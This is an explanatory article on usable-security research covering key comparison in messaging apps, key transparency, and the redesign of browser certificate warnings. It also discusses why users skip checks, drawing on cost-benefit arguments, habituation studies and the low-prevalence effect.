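In everyday use, a changed key is also a very weak sign of danger. Keys change whenever somebody reinstalls the app, so a user who assumes that a friend has done so will almost always be right. When Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues wrote *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (2021), they knew of no attack that had subverted the key server of a widely used messaging app. In 2016 WhatsApp showed notices of changed keys only to users who had switched them on.

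### Instruction helps a great deal

*Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2017) studied pairs of friends using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. One friend had to send the other a credit card number, and both had to make sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. Only two of the first twelve pairs compared keys, and the success rate across the three apps was 14%.

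The other pairs checked each other's identity by listening for their friend's voice, looking at their face on video, or asking questions only the friend could answer. These are sensible ways to catch an impostor, but they don't detect a man in the middle, who passes on the real friend's words, voice and face. The participants didn't consider that an attacker could sit between two genuine people and change nothing.

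Another 24 pairs first read six short slides explaining that a hacker could intercept their messages and that they needed to see the same key as their friend. The slides didn't show where to find the key. The success rate rose to 79%, with 96% for Viber, 79% for WhatsApp and 63% for Messenger. Similarly, in an earlier study by Herzberg and Leibowitz, which Vaziripour and colleagues summarise, most of the 39 participants failed at first, and about three-quarters succeeded after further instruction.

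The 79% is slightly too high because it includes pairs who compared keys in unsafe ways. Ten pairs using Messenger and seven using WhatsApp sent the key as a text message within the conversation they were testing, where a man in the middle could replace it. At most 44 of the 72 attempts (61%) succeeded using methods that the researchers classed as secure. Viber avoided the problem by showing the key only during a call that the app had set up.

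Most people can compare keys when someone tells them why it matters. They might not do it later without a prompt, particularly since finding and completing the comparison took about eleven minutes.

There is little evidence on how often people check keys outside the laboratory, but what exists is consistent. The security researcher Peter Gutmann asked two large organisations about SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers that shows a key fingerprint on the first connection. The organisations had several thousand computer-literate users between them. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), a University of York study, reports that their staff could not recall a single case of anyone confirming a fingerprint through a separate channel.

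### How well do people compare long codes?

The York study tested how well people compare the digits when they do check. Each of 162 online participants saw 20 pairs of codes and had to say whether each pair matched. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed in only one group of five digits. The researchers put that group just after the middle, where people pay least attention.

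| Length of code | Near-matches wrongly accepted | Identical codes wrongly rejected | Computations needed to forge a near-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% | about 500 million |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% | about 5 × 10²⁸ |

When the codes were as long as those Signal and WhatsApp use, participants accepted nearly half of the near-matches, and 31% accepted all four. Shorter codes were easier to compare but far easier to forge.

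The researchers conclude that these codes give considerably less security than people usually assume. That is true against an attacker who can make near-matches, but few could, as the last column shows. At a trillion computations a second, the 60-digit forgery would take more than a billion years. An attacker who only swaps in a false key produces an unrelated code for that half of the safety number, and people usually spot codes that differ throughout. Even so, 22 people, about 12% of those who finished the study, got at least one completely different pair wrong and were excluded.

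People make fewer mistakes when the code is written in other ways. For *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues had 1,047 people compare codes in six formats. Participants missed 10.4% of near-matches in hexadecimal, the mix of digits and letters that PGP uses. They missed 6.3% in plain digits and 3.0% when software turned the code into odd but grammatical sentences, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer."

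These error rates are much lower than those the York researchers found, and they suggest that Dechand's participants were unusually attentive. Both experiments probably overstate how well real users detect attacks, because both contained many attacks. In preliminary tests by Dechand and colleagues, people caught a much higher share of attacks when attacks were more frequent. In their main experiment, one comparison in ten was an attack, whereas a Signal user could compare codes for a lifetime without encountering one.

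### Letting software compare the keys

With key transparency, software does most of the key comparison. The company keeps a record of every user's public keys. It can add to this record but can't secretly rewrite it, and other parties' software audits it.

1. The company's server lists each account's public key in a directory. Software condenses the whole directory into a short digest, which changes if any entry changes. The company publishes a new digest with every update.
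2. When Alice's app checks Bob's key, the server must prove that this exact key appears under Bob's account in the directory that produced the published digest.
3. Bob's app looks up Bob's own entry and checks that it contains only his keys.
4. Independent auditors check that each version of the directory only adds to the one before, so the company can't insert a false key for an hour and then erase the evidence.

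A dishonest server could enter a false key for Bob in the directory, but Bob's app would find it there. The server could instead show Alice a doctored copy of the directory, but the copy's digest would not match the one everybody else sees. Key transparency makes either attempt likely to leave evidence, though it doesn't stop the server from trying.

Apple, Meta and Signal have all built such systems. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* says that iMessage's automatic checks can detect a server that shows different directories to different people. Meta (2023) announced key transparency for WhatsApp in April 2023, and Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced its extension to a second app. CyberInsider reports that the internet company Cloudflare audits both directories and shows their state on a public dashboard. Signal added Automatic Key Verification in 2026. The security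 firm Trail of Bits (2026) wrote and operates one of its three auditors.

"Safety numbers have been in Signal for years and hardly anyone ever used them," a manager at the device-management company Jamf said in TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks*. He said Signal had now moved the burden of proof off the user.

Automatic verification has taken over most of the work of checking keys, but the user still has to start the check. According to Signal's *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Alice opens Bob's profile, chooses "View Safety Number" and taps "Verify automatically". A green tick appears if the check succeeds. This is far easier than comparing 60 digits, and Alice can do it without arranging anything with Bob. But she must still remember to look for the tick. Bob's phone continually checks his directory entry, but it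 would miss a false key that a server gave Alice and left out of the directory. If Alice's app examines the key it received only when she taps, the false key could go unnoticed until she does. This attack would be risky to try on many people, because the attacker can't know in advance who will tap.

The automatic check isn't always available either. Alice needs Bob's phone number, so it doesn't work for people who know each other only by Signal username. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* says that it may also stop working when a contact changes number, and advises users to compare safety numbers by hand if it does. Meta gives WhatsApp users similar advice when the automatic check reports that a connection may not be secure. Users are therefore asked to compare by hand just when there may be a real attack, and they will probably never have done so before.

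Key transparency also can't verify that an account belongs to the person Alice has in mind. The directory ties a key to a phone number or an account, much as a certificate ties one to a web address. If a stranger texts Alice from an unfamiliar number, claiming to be Bob with a new phone, and she saves the number under Bob's name, the automatic check will still pass because she has the right key for that number.

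## Why do people click through certificate warnings, and what made more of them stop?

A certificate warning is the full-page message that a browser shows when it can't confirm that it has reached the website named in the address bar. Like a changed key in Signal, a faulty certificate could mean an attack but usually has a harmless cause. Unlike a missing padlock, the warning stops people until they respond, and browser makers can count their responses. In 2013 the counts showed that people obeyed most kinds of browser warning but clicked through most of Chrome's certificate warnings. Google spent the next few years trying to get more people to obey them.

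### One page for attacks and mistakes

When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, the site sends its certificate and the browser checks three main things.

1. A chain of signatures must link the certificate to an authority on the browser's list. Authorities usually sign through go-betweens called intermediate certificates, which the site should send along with its own.
2. The certificate must cover the name in the address bar.
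3. Today's date must fall between the certificate's start and end dates.

If any check fails, the browser shows the warning instead of the page. A thief on the network might make a certificate in the bank's name, which fails the first check because no authority has signed it. The administrator of a small library might also make a certificate for the library's own site, to save the trouble of getting one from an authority, and it fails for the same reason. In both cases the certificate has the right name but no acceptable signature, and the browser can't determine who made it or why. *Do you trust this website?*, a post on the GNOME software project's blog site, points out that the user can't tell either.

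To find out where harmless warnings come from, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users had volunteered over a year. They attributed an error to the site if Google's web crawler, a program that visits websites to index them, had recently encountered the same error there. They used other rules to identify faults in the user's device or network. With all these rules, they found a cause for 63% of the reports, split about equally between websites and users' devices or networks.

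A third of the warnings on Windows came from computers with the wrong date. A computer whose clock is a week behind will reject a certificate issued yesterday, because the certificate's start date appears to be in the future. On Android, 36% of warnings came from sites that had failed to send their intermediate certificates, which Chrome could fetch on most other systems. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi caused some of the rest by diverting people to a login page. So did office and school filters that decrypt traffic to inspect it and substitute certificates that the user's device doesn't recognise.

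Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose certificate errors generated the most reports. Acer and colleagues worry that this trains people to click through warnings on pages where they pay their taxes.

The reports can't show how many warnings came from real attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can block the report as well.

### Two laboratory studies that disagreed

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 409 people about the certificate warnings in three browsers. Fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then had 100 people look up information on their bank's website and a university library's, with a certificate warning appearing before each site. Most continued past the warnings.

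In *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies* (2011), Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated the experiment with 100 participants who were more representative of the public. The table gives the share of participants who clicked through in each study, as summarised in *Alice in Warningland*.

| Warning | Library site, 2009 | Bank site, 2009 | Bank site, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 95% | 90% | not tested |
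| Firefox 3 (3.5 in 2011) | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 100% | 90% | 72% |

Firefox 2 showed its certificate warning in a small dialog box, and Internet Explorer 7 used a full page that people could pass with one click. Firefox 3 also used a full page but made people go through several steps to get past it, which seemed to work well in 2009. Sunshine and colleagues also tried two warnings of their own design, which did better overall than the browsers' warnings, but many people ignored them too.

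In the later study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues concluded that the setting had inflated the click-through rates in both studies. That fits the 2007 bank experiment, in which people using their own accounts were more cautious than people playing a role.

Firefox's warning beat Internet Explorer's by 35 percentage points in the first study but lost by 8 in the second. The reversal would not have happened if the laboratory had only added the same amount to every rate. Small groups and a change in Firefox's wording may account for some of it, but either way, a designer could not have relied on these results to choose which warning to copy.

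### What people did with 25 million real warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt avoided the laboratory problem by using statistics that some Firefox and Chrome users let their browsers send. They recorded these click-through rates in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

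People heeded warnings more often than many security experts had expected. Akhawe and Felt quote a famous line that, given a choice between dancing pigs and security, "the user will pick dancing pigs ...", but five of the six clickthrough rates are at or below a third. The comparison within Chrome is the strongest evidence because it holds the browser constant. Chrome's users clicked through 18% of phishing warnings and 70% of certificate warnings, so they were not simply ignoring every warning.

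Users had more reason to heed malware and phishing warnings than certificate warnings, whether or not they knew it. Google's list of malware and phishing sites was almost never wrong, so nearly every click past one of those warnings was a mistake. Many certificate warnings were false alarms, so an unknown share of the 70% came to no harm, and some of those people may have judged correctly.

At least some people read the certificate warnings. Chrome's warnings stated the fault in the first paragraph, and people continued past 82% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox left the fault out of its main page and listed it in a final confirmation box. The type of fault made little difference there, and between 80% and 88% of people confirmed for all the common faults. The contrast suggests Chrome's users were responding partly to the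 words. But unrecognised issuers were also the most common fault, and people dismissed those warnings fastest, so habituation may explain some of the difference.

Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. Firefox users on Windows clicked through 9% of phishing warnings. Those on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35%, even though Linux doesn't protect people from typing a password into a fake site.

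The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings was harder to explain. Some of it may have come from how often each browser repeated a warning, since this could produce different rates from the same behavior. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox by default remembered the decision to proceed, so it would show two warnings and record one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome in 2013 warned again at every visit, so it would show ten warnings and record nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

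Chrome also refused to open some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed. Such refusals made up 20% of Chrome's certificate errors and 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt left them out because the user had no choice. If nobody would have continued to those sites anyway, the omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox's figure is also less certain than Chrome's because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions.

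### Firefox's warning inside Chrome

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed Firefox's warning to Chrome users over ten days in August 2013. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) Chrome randomly assigned some users to its normal warning or to one of six experimental ones, and the researchers recorded 130,754 warnings.

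People clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's normal warnings and 56.1% of the copies of Firefox's warning, so appearance accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The real Firefox warning also ended with the confirmation box, where about 15% of people turned back. If the box had a similar effect on the copies, design would account for about 20 points. The researchers therefore attributed between a third and a half of the gap to design and couldn't explain the rest.

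The team was more successful at ruling out possible causes. Psychologists had found that people behave more responsibly near a picture of watching eyes, even a drawn one, so the team tested versions of Chrome's warning with a policeman, a criminal and, for comparison, a traffic light. The policeman made no useful difference to the click-through rate (68.9%). The criminal lowered it to 66.5%, a statistically significant drop but too small to matter. The rate for the Firefox copy stayed at 56% when the team removed the human figure, and also when they restyled the copy in Google's colours.

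Requiring one more click barely helped either. Of the people who clicked "I Understand the Risks" on the copy of Firefox's warning, 98% also clicked the button that appeared next. Most people seem to have decided before the first click. The likely remaining reasons Firefox's warning worked better were its wording, layout and choice of default button.

### Chrome's opinionated design

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested the wording separately from the design. Chrome's old heading was "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", above text that mentioned security credentials and the computer's operating system. The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The old text scored at a US eleventh-grade level on a standard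 readability formula, and the new text scored between sixth and seventh grade.

The team also gave the page what they called an opinionated design, meaning one that uses visual cues to promote the recommended choice. Somebody who reads nothing should still be able to see what to do. The design had three elements:

- The button for leaving is bright blue and stands out against the page. Google uses the same style for the main action in its other products, so people have learned to treat it as the default.
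- The option to continue is a dark grey text link. On the old page, the safe and unsafe choices had looked equally prominent.
- The link to continue stays out of sight until the user clicks "Advanced". Finding it takes some effort and gives the user another moment to think. The designers also expected people to infer that the browser didn't recommend a choice it had tucked away.

The team kept solid red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which were far more reliable than certificate warnings, because they didn't want false alarms about certificates to make people trust those warnings less. They gave the certificate page a grey background with a red padlock, and tried yellow as an alternative.

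A test in the summer of 2014 compared four combinations on people using pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group. The results this time are for adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue.

| Wording | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | Opinionated, grey | 58.3% |
| New | Opinionated, yellow | 53.3% |

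The new wording alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the new design raised it by another 26 points. Chrome 37 brought the grey version to ordinary users in August 2014, and their adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the rise.

Every group had either both the blue button and the hidden link or neither, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Some people may have stopped because they thought they had no alternative, since "Advanced" doesn't plainly offer a way through, as "I Understand the Risks" does. So hiding the link may have had an effect, even though hardly anyone in the 2014 results had changed their mind between two clicks.

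Felt and colleagues took seriously the possibility that people stopped because they couldn't find the link to proceed, since they wanted to convince people rather than trick them. Some participants in Sunshine's study had asked to switch browsers after struggling to get past Firefox's warning. The Chrome team monitored its help pages and saw no complaints from people who couldn't find the link. This is mildly reassuring, but people who give up or switch browsers don't usually complain.

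### People stopped without knowing why

The team's first choice of goal was comprehension, and adherence was its second. It wanted users to understand that the attacker is somewhere on the network between them and the website, so it doesn't matter whether the website itself is honest. Users should also understand that the data at risk is whatever they keep on that site, and that the warning may be a false alarm, which is less likely on a well-run site that normally works.

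They tested these three points with 7,537 survey responses. Each question included a picture of a warning in a neutral layout, with either the text from one of four browsers or the proposed new text.

In one question, people chose between two possible consequences of ignoring the warning while checking email. With Chrome's old text, 38% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over a malware infection. With the new text, 49% did, which is higher but still about the 50% expected from random guessing.

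Another question asked what a hacker might see if the person ignored the warning at Bank of America's website. Only 18% of those who saw the new text chose the correct answer, bank statements, while 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. No browser's wording made a measurable difference. This is a strict test, because the people who chose "All of the above" did recognize that their bank statements were at risk. They overestimated the danger, and people who do that will probably still leave the site.

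People were better at judging when a warning might be a false alarm. Whichever warning text they saw, they rated an attack as more likely when they were paying bills online than when they were watching films.

The new wording slightly improved one part of comprehension but hardly changed behaviour. The new design changed behaviour a great deal without adding any information. Felt and colleagues had followed the best advice available for improving both comprehension and behaviour. They suspect that the advice on comprehension conflicts with itself, because a short warning without jargon can't easily be specific and complete.

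Better comprehension might not have helped users much. The GNOME post argues that trusting a website is a reason to stop at a certificate warning. People who trust a site have more to lose from tampering than people with no account there, and they should expect its certificate to work. Some users reason the opposite way. Felt and colleagues describe an earlier interview study in which six non-experts said they could ignore certificate warnings on banking sites because banks have good security.

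The GNOME post makes the stronger argument, but the findings of Acer and colleagues weaken it. About half the faults they could diagnose were on the user's device or network. A slow clock on the device, for example, will trigger warnings even on a well-run bank's website. Even a user who understood certificates perfectly would often lack the facts to tell whether a warning was real.

### "I'd assume that the malware block is in error"

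People also click through malware warnings because they trust the website, even though these warnings are rarely false. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) analysed nearly 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about sites that weren't. The daily rate ranged from 16% to 54% for sites in their history but stayed fairly steady for other sites.

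The researchers also asked 1,386 people to imagine seeing the warning after clicking a link from a friend or on a song-lyrics site. In the simplest version, 37% said they would continue if the link led to YouTube, and 3% if it led to a blog they had never heard of. One participant assumed the block was a mistake because YouTube is so well known. Another said they used it almost every day and had never had a problem.

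This reasoning has some basis, because a long record of safe visits is real evidence about a site. But people who rely on it overlook that attackers break into reputable sites or get malicious advertisements onto them. In February 2013, for example, attackers compromised an advertising network, and Chrome began showing malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News. The click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, even though the sites' familiarity should have raised it. News outlets were reporting the incident and advising people to heed the warnings, so confirmation from a second source may have persuaded people who would have doubted the browser's warning on its own.

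Google's own explanations were less persuasive. In one version of the survey, participants could open pages with more information, but those who opened them continued to the site at the same rate as everyone else. Several complained that the general guide was too long or too vague to tell them what was wrong with the site.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder et al., 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. It found that people had many reasons for stopping or continuing, which depended on the situation, and that no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. Reeder and colleagues concluded that further progress would mean clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

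Surveys of this kind may undercount habituation, because people who click automatically can still give a reason when asked. In 2013, people who continued past Chrome's certificate warning did so within a second and a half almost half the time, which left little time to weigh reasons. Chrome has since redesigned the warning, and habits may have changed too.

### Is adherence enough?

Felt, who worked on Chrome's security team, gave three goals for certificate warnings in her slides for *Improving SSL warnings*. Browsers should warn only when there is an attack, users should understand the warning, and users should follow its advice. The redesign made good progress on getting users to follow the advice, but very little on helping them understand the warning.

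There is a reasonable case for accepting that some users will turn back without understanding the warning. When neither the browser nor the user can tell an attack from a fault, turning back is usually the less harmful mistake. The user loses access to a page or is delayed, while continuing during an attack can expose everything in an account. The risk is much greater for some people, such as the Syrians Felt and colleagues mention, who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. Pressing the blue button makes people in that position safer even if they misunderstand what it means.

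Felt and colleagues also argue in their 2014 paper that low click-through rates might push site owners to get valid certificates. This argument is weaker, because many site owners use faulty certificates on purpose. Acer and colleagues cite a survey of 755 web developers in which two-thirds of those with faulty certificates had deployed them deliberately, for example on test servers or on pages not meant for the public. Other warnings appear because the visitor's clock is wrong, which site owners can't correct.

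The main objection is that nobody knows how many of the people who turned back were in danger. Chrome's statistics don't distinguish attacks from false alarms, so adherence during real attacks could be higher or lower than 62%. The 25-point rise amounted to roughly five million extra refusals in about the first four weeks after the release, counting only users who shared their statistics. If attacks are rare, nearly all of those refusals kept people away from harmless pages.

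People who stop at a warning without being convinced by it may also reach the site another way. Google could have brought the click-through rate for malware warnings to zero by removing the option to continue. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that it didn't because a determined user might turn off the protection or open the site in a browser that didn't block it. Someone could do the same after a certificate warning, and Chrome would still record them as having stopped.

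Akhawe and Felt describe two views of what a certificate warning should do. The first is that it should give people enough information to recognise false alarms and continue past them. The second is that everybody should stop every time, and browser makers should get rid of the false alarms. The first view requires users to understand the warning, which they failed to do even with the best available wording, and to have facts that they often lack. The second looks more achievable, but it is fair to users only if the false alarms go away.

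To reduce certificate warnings, Acer and colleagues made Chrome on Android fetch missing intermediate certificates itself, and the share of Android warnings with that cause fell from 36% to 3%. They also made Chrome send people to the version of a site that worked when its certificate covered only one of "example.com" and "www.example.com". In all, they expected four such changes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings.

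When a wrong clock causes a certificate error, Chrome shows a separate page that tells people their clock is wrong and asks them to correct it. The page has no option to continue, so an attacker gains nothing by imitating a clock problem. People corrected the clock before leaving the page in 53% of cases. When Chrome showed the general certificate warning for the same fault, which could only advise them to stay away from the site, they did so in 3.9% of cases.

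By 2017, people heeded about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 30% four years earlier, according to Acer and colleagues. Chrome had also changed how it remembered people's decisions, so some of that rise may come from how responses were counted rather than from a change in behavior.

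## Why do people stop checking even when they know how?

In Vaziripour's study of messaging apps, most of the friends could compare keys after reading six slides about eavesdroppers, but it took them about eleven minutes. Someone who has learned to do this might reasonably decide that an attack that almost never happens isn't worth eleven minutes. Other people intend to check but stop noticing the signal, or look for the danger and miss it. Researchers attribute these lapses to the time and effort of checking, to habituation, and to the rarity of real attacks. The remedies differ, so it matters which explanation is right in a given case.

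### What a check has to earn

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who reject security advice are usually right to do so. Advice takes time from everybody every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is less than Δp × H, where H is the harm an attack does to a victim and Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of becoming one. For a single check, the rule is that checking pays when

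base rate × loss × chance of catching the danger > cost of the check.

Suppose checking a web address takes five seconds and a person's time is worth $30 an hour, so each check costs about 4.2 cents. If an attack would cost the person $500 and the check catches 90% of attacks, it saves an average of $450 per attack. The check pays only if more than about one visit in 10,800 is an attack. The eleven-minute key comparison costs each person $5.50, so on the same assumptions it pays only if more than about one conversation in 82 is under attack. Most people don't have far more than $500 to lose, though a dissident may.

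Herley did a similar calculation for phishing. An earlier estimate put the share of users who fell victim each year at 0.37%, and Herley assumed that each victim would spend ten hours clearing up. Spread over all users, that comes to 2.2 minutes per person per year. Reading web addresses carefully for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Even advice that ended phishing altogether would save each user only 0.36 seconds a day. Herley also estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, only 33 cents for each adult online, and banks refunded most of it.

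The weak point in these calculations is the base rate, which nobody knows for most attacks. Herley complained about this lack of data, yet judged that essentially all certificate warnings were false alarms because there was no evidence that one had ever saved anybody. But a warning that worked would seldom leave evidence, since the person would just close the page. Herley also observed that phishers of the time avoided certificates because a faulty one would trigger a warning. If so, the warnings limited what attackers could do even when nobody saw one, and counting the people saved would miss that benefit.

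The effort of checking also adds up from one check to the next. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The main factors were the burdens and benefits to the employee, both real and anticipated. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold and then comply less, as if each had a limited budget of effort for security. Adding a trivial rule may therefore make employees less likely to follow an important one.

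Seventeen interviews can't show how large such a budget is, or whether it works like a budget. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people broke rules mainly because they saw security as conflicting with productive work. The budget would explain why someone might skip a check that passes Herley's test. The check may be worth five seconds on its own, but by mid-afternoon the person has already dealt with a password change, two login codes and a training video.

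### Why most alarms are false

If checking every visit is too expensive, software can do the looking and call for a person only when something seems wrong. Suppose that one visit in 10,000 is an attack. A very good detector raises the alarm for 99% of attacks and for only 1% of harmless visits. Over a million visits, it produces these results:

| | Attacks | Harmless visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
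| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real (99 out of 10,098). The detector flags only one in 100 harmless visits, but there are 9,999 harmless visits for every attack. Catching the one attack it misses would add only one true alarm. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 harmless visits, to make even half the alarms real.

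By the cost rule, the alarms still deserve attention even though nearly all of them are false. An alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 102. At that rate, a five-second look that caught 90% of attacks would cost four cents of someone's time and save $4.41 on average. Even someone who can't tell whether the alarm is real should turn back unless reaching the page is worth more than about $4.90 to them, or ten minutes of their time.

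But someone who gets one alarm a week will wait about two years, on average, for a real one. By then they will have seen about a hundred false alarms, and if they clicked through those, they learned each time that clicking through was safe. If attacks are a hundred times rarer, at one in a million visits, only about one alarm in 10,100 is real. The five-second look is then barely worth the time, and turning back is worth only five cents.

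### Attention fades with repetition

Habituation would make people pay less and less attention to a warning they saw often enough, even if it was right every time. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) put people in a brain scanner and repeatedly showed them the same security warnings and ordinary software screens. Activity in the parts of the brain that process vision fell sharply for the warnings and less for the ordinary screens. The researchers concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works and doesn't show that users are careless.

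*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported "a dramatic drop" after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). The study also tested a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance. It held people's attention better than a fixed warning, both in a brain scanner and in a test that tracked mouse movements.

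These experiments packed many warnings into one session, so the team next spread them over a working week. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes daily for five days, with each person scanned at the same time of day. Every day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed in with ordinary software screens, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four variations, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. On average, people's eyes came to rest on an image 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the changing warnings.

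People who look less at a warning may still recognise it and do the safe thing, just as a driver can obey a stop sign without studying it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to measure what people did. They asked students to install and review three apps each weekday for three weeks, on their own Android phones, from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. They told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Everyone passed a quiz on these four permissions before starting.

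The 102 students who stayed beyond the first week saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warning kept changing refused 76%. The students knew the rule and, at the end, still rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7, but many had stopped following the rule.

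Habituation may not explain the whole fall. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for the students who saw changing warnings, and those students stayed much more careful. That accounts for the 21-point gap between the groups, but not for the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing, which could be slower habituation, a growing sense that the warnings didn't matter, or boredom with the task. The odds of refusing a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, as we would expect from habituation, but the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

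Habituated people may also miss new information. In a 2013 online experiment described by Vance and colleagues, people saw a message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. People may even be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, examines whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to rare security warnings that resemble them. Android users received nearly 26 notifications a day in one large survey cited by Vance and colleagues. If the carry-over is strong, showing security warnings less often won't be enough to keep them noticeable, because other notifications will still habituate people to them.

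### Rare dangers are harder to find

Even people who keep checking miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in cluttered pictures, somewhat as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

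After a long run of pictures without a target, people seem to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that correct detections and false alarms both usually fall when targets become rare, which fits this account. Some of this is sensible, because if almost nothing is a bomb, an odd shape in a suitcase is probably a hairdryer. But people don't choose the change and can't easily undo it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*, Wolfe said that people he warned about the effect would "say 'yes, yes, yes' and then miss it". He does the same when he takes part in his own experiments.

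Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share of the cancers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the miss rate in the ordinary screening work was as high as 30%.

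The effect may be even larger for very rare things. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in airport luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had seldom seen the rarest items and may not have known what they looked like.

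In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this effect with email. Participants played office clerks, each handling 300 messages that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. However, the experiment was small, with 33 students according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). At the 1% rate, each person received only three attacks, so if the students were split equally among the three rates, the result for that rate rests on about 33 attack emails.

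A better spam filter lets fewer attacks through, which makes people worse at spotting the ones that remain. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox. The filter still helps a great deal, though less than its designers might expect. On Wolfe's figures, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 targets if 500 pictures contained one, but only 3 if 10 did. If rarity didn't make targets harder to spot, they would miss fewer than 1 of those 10.

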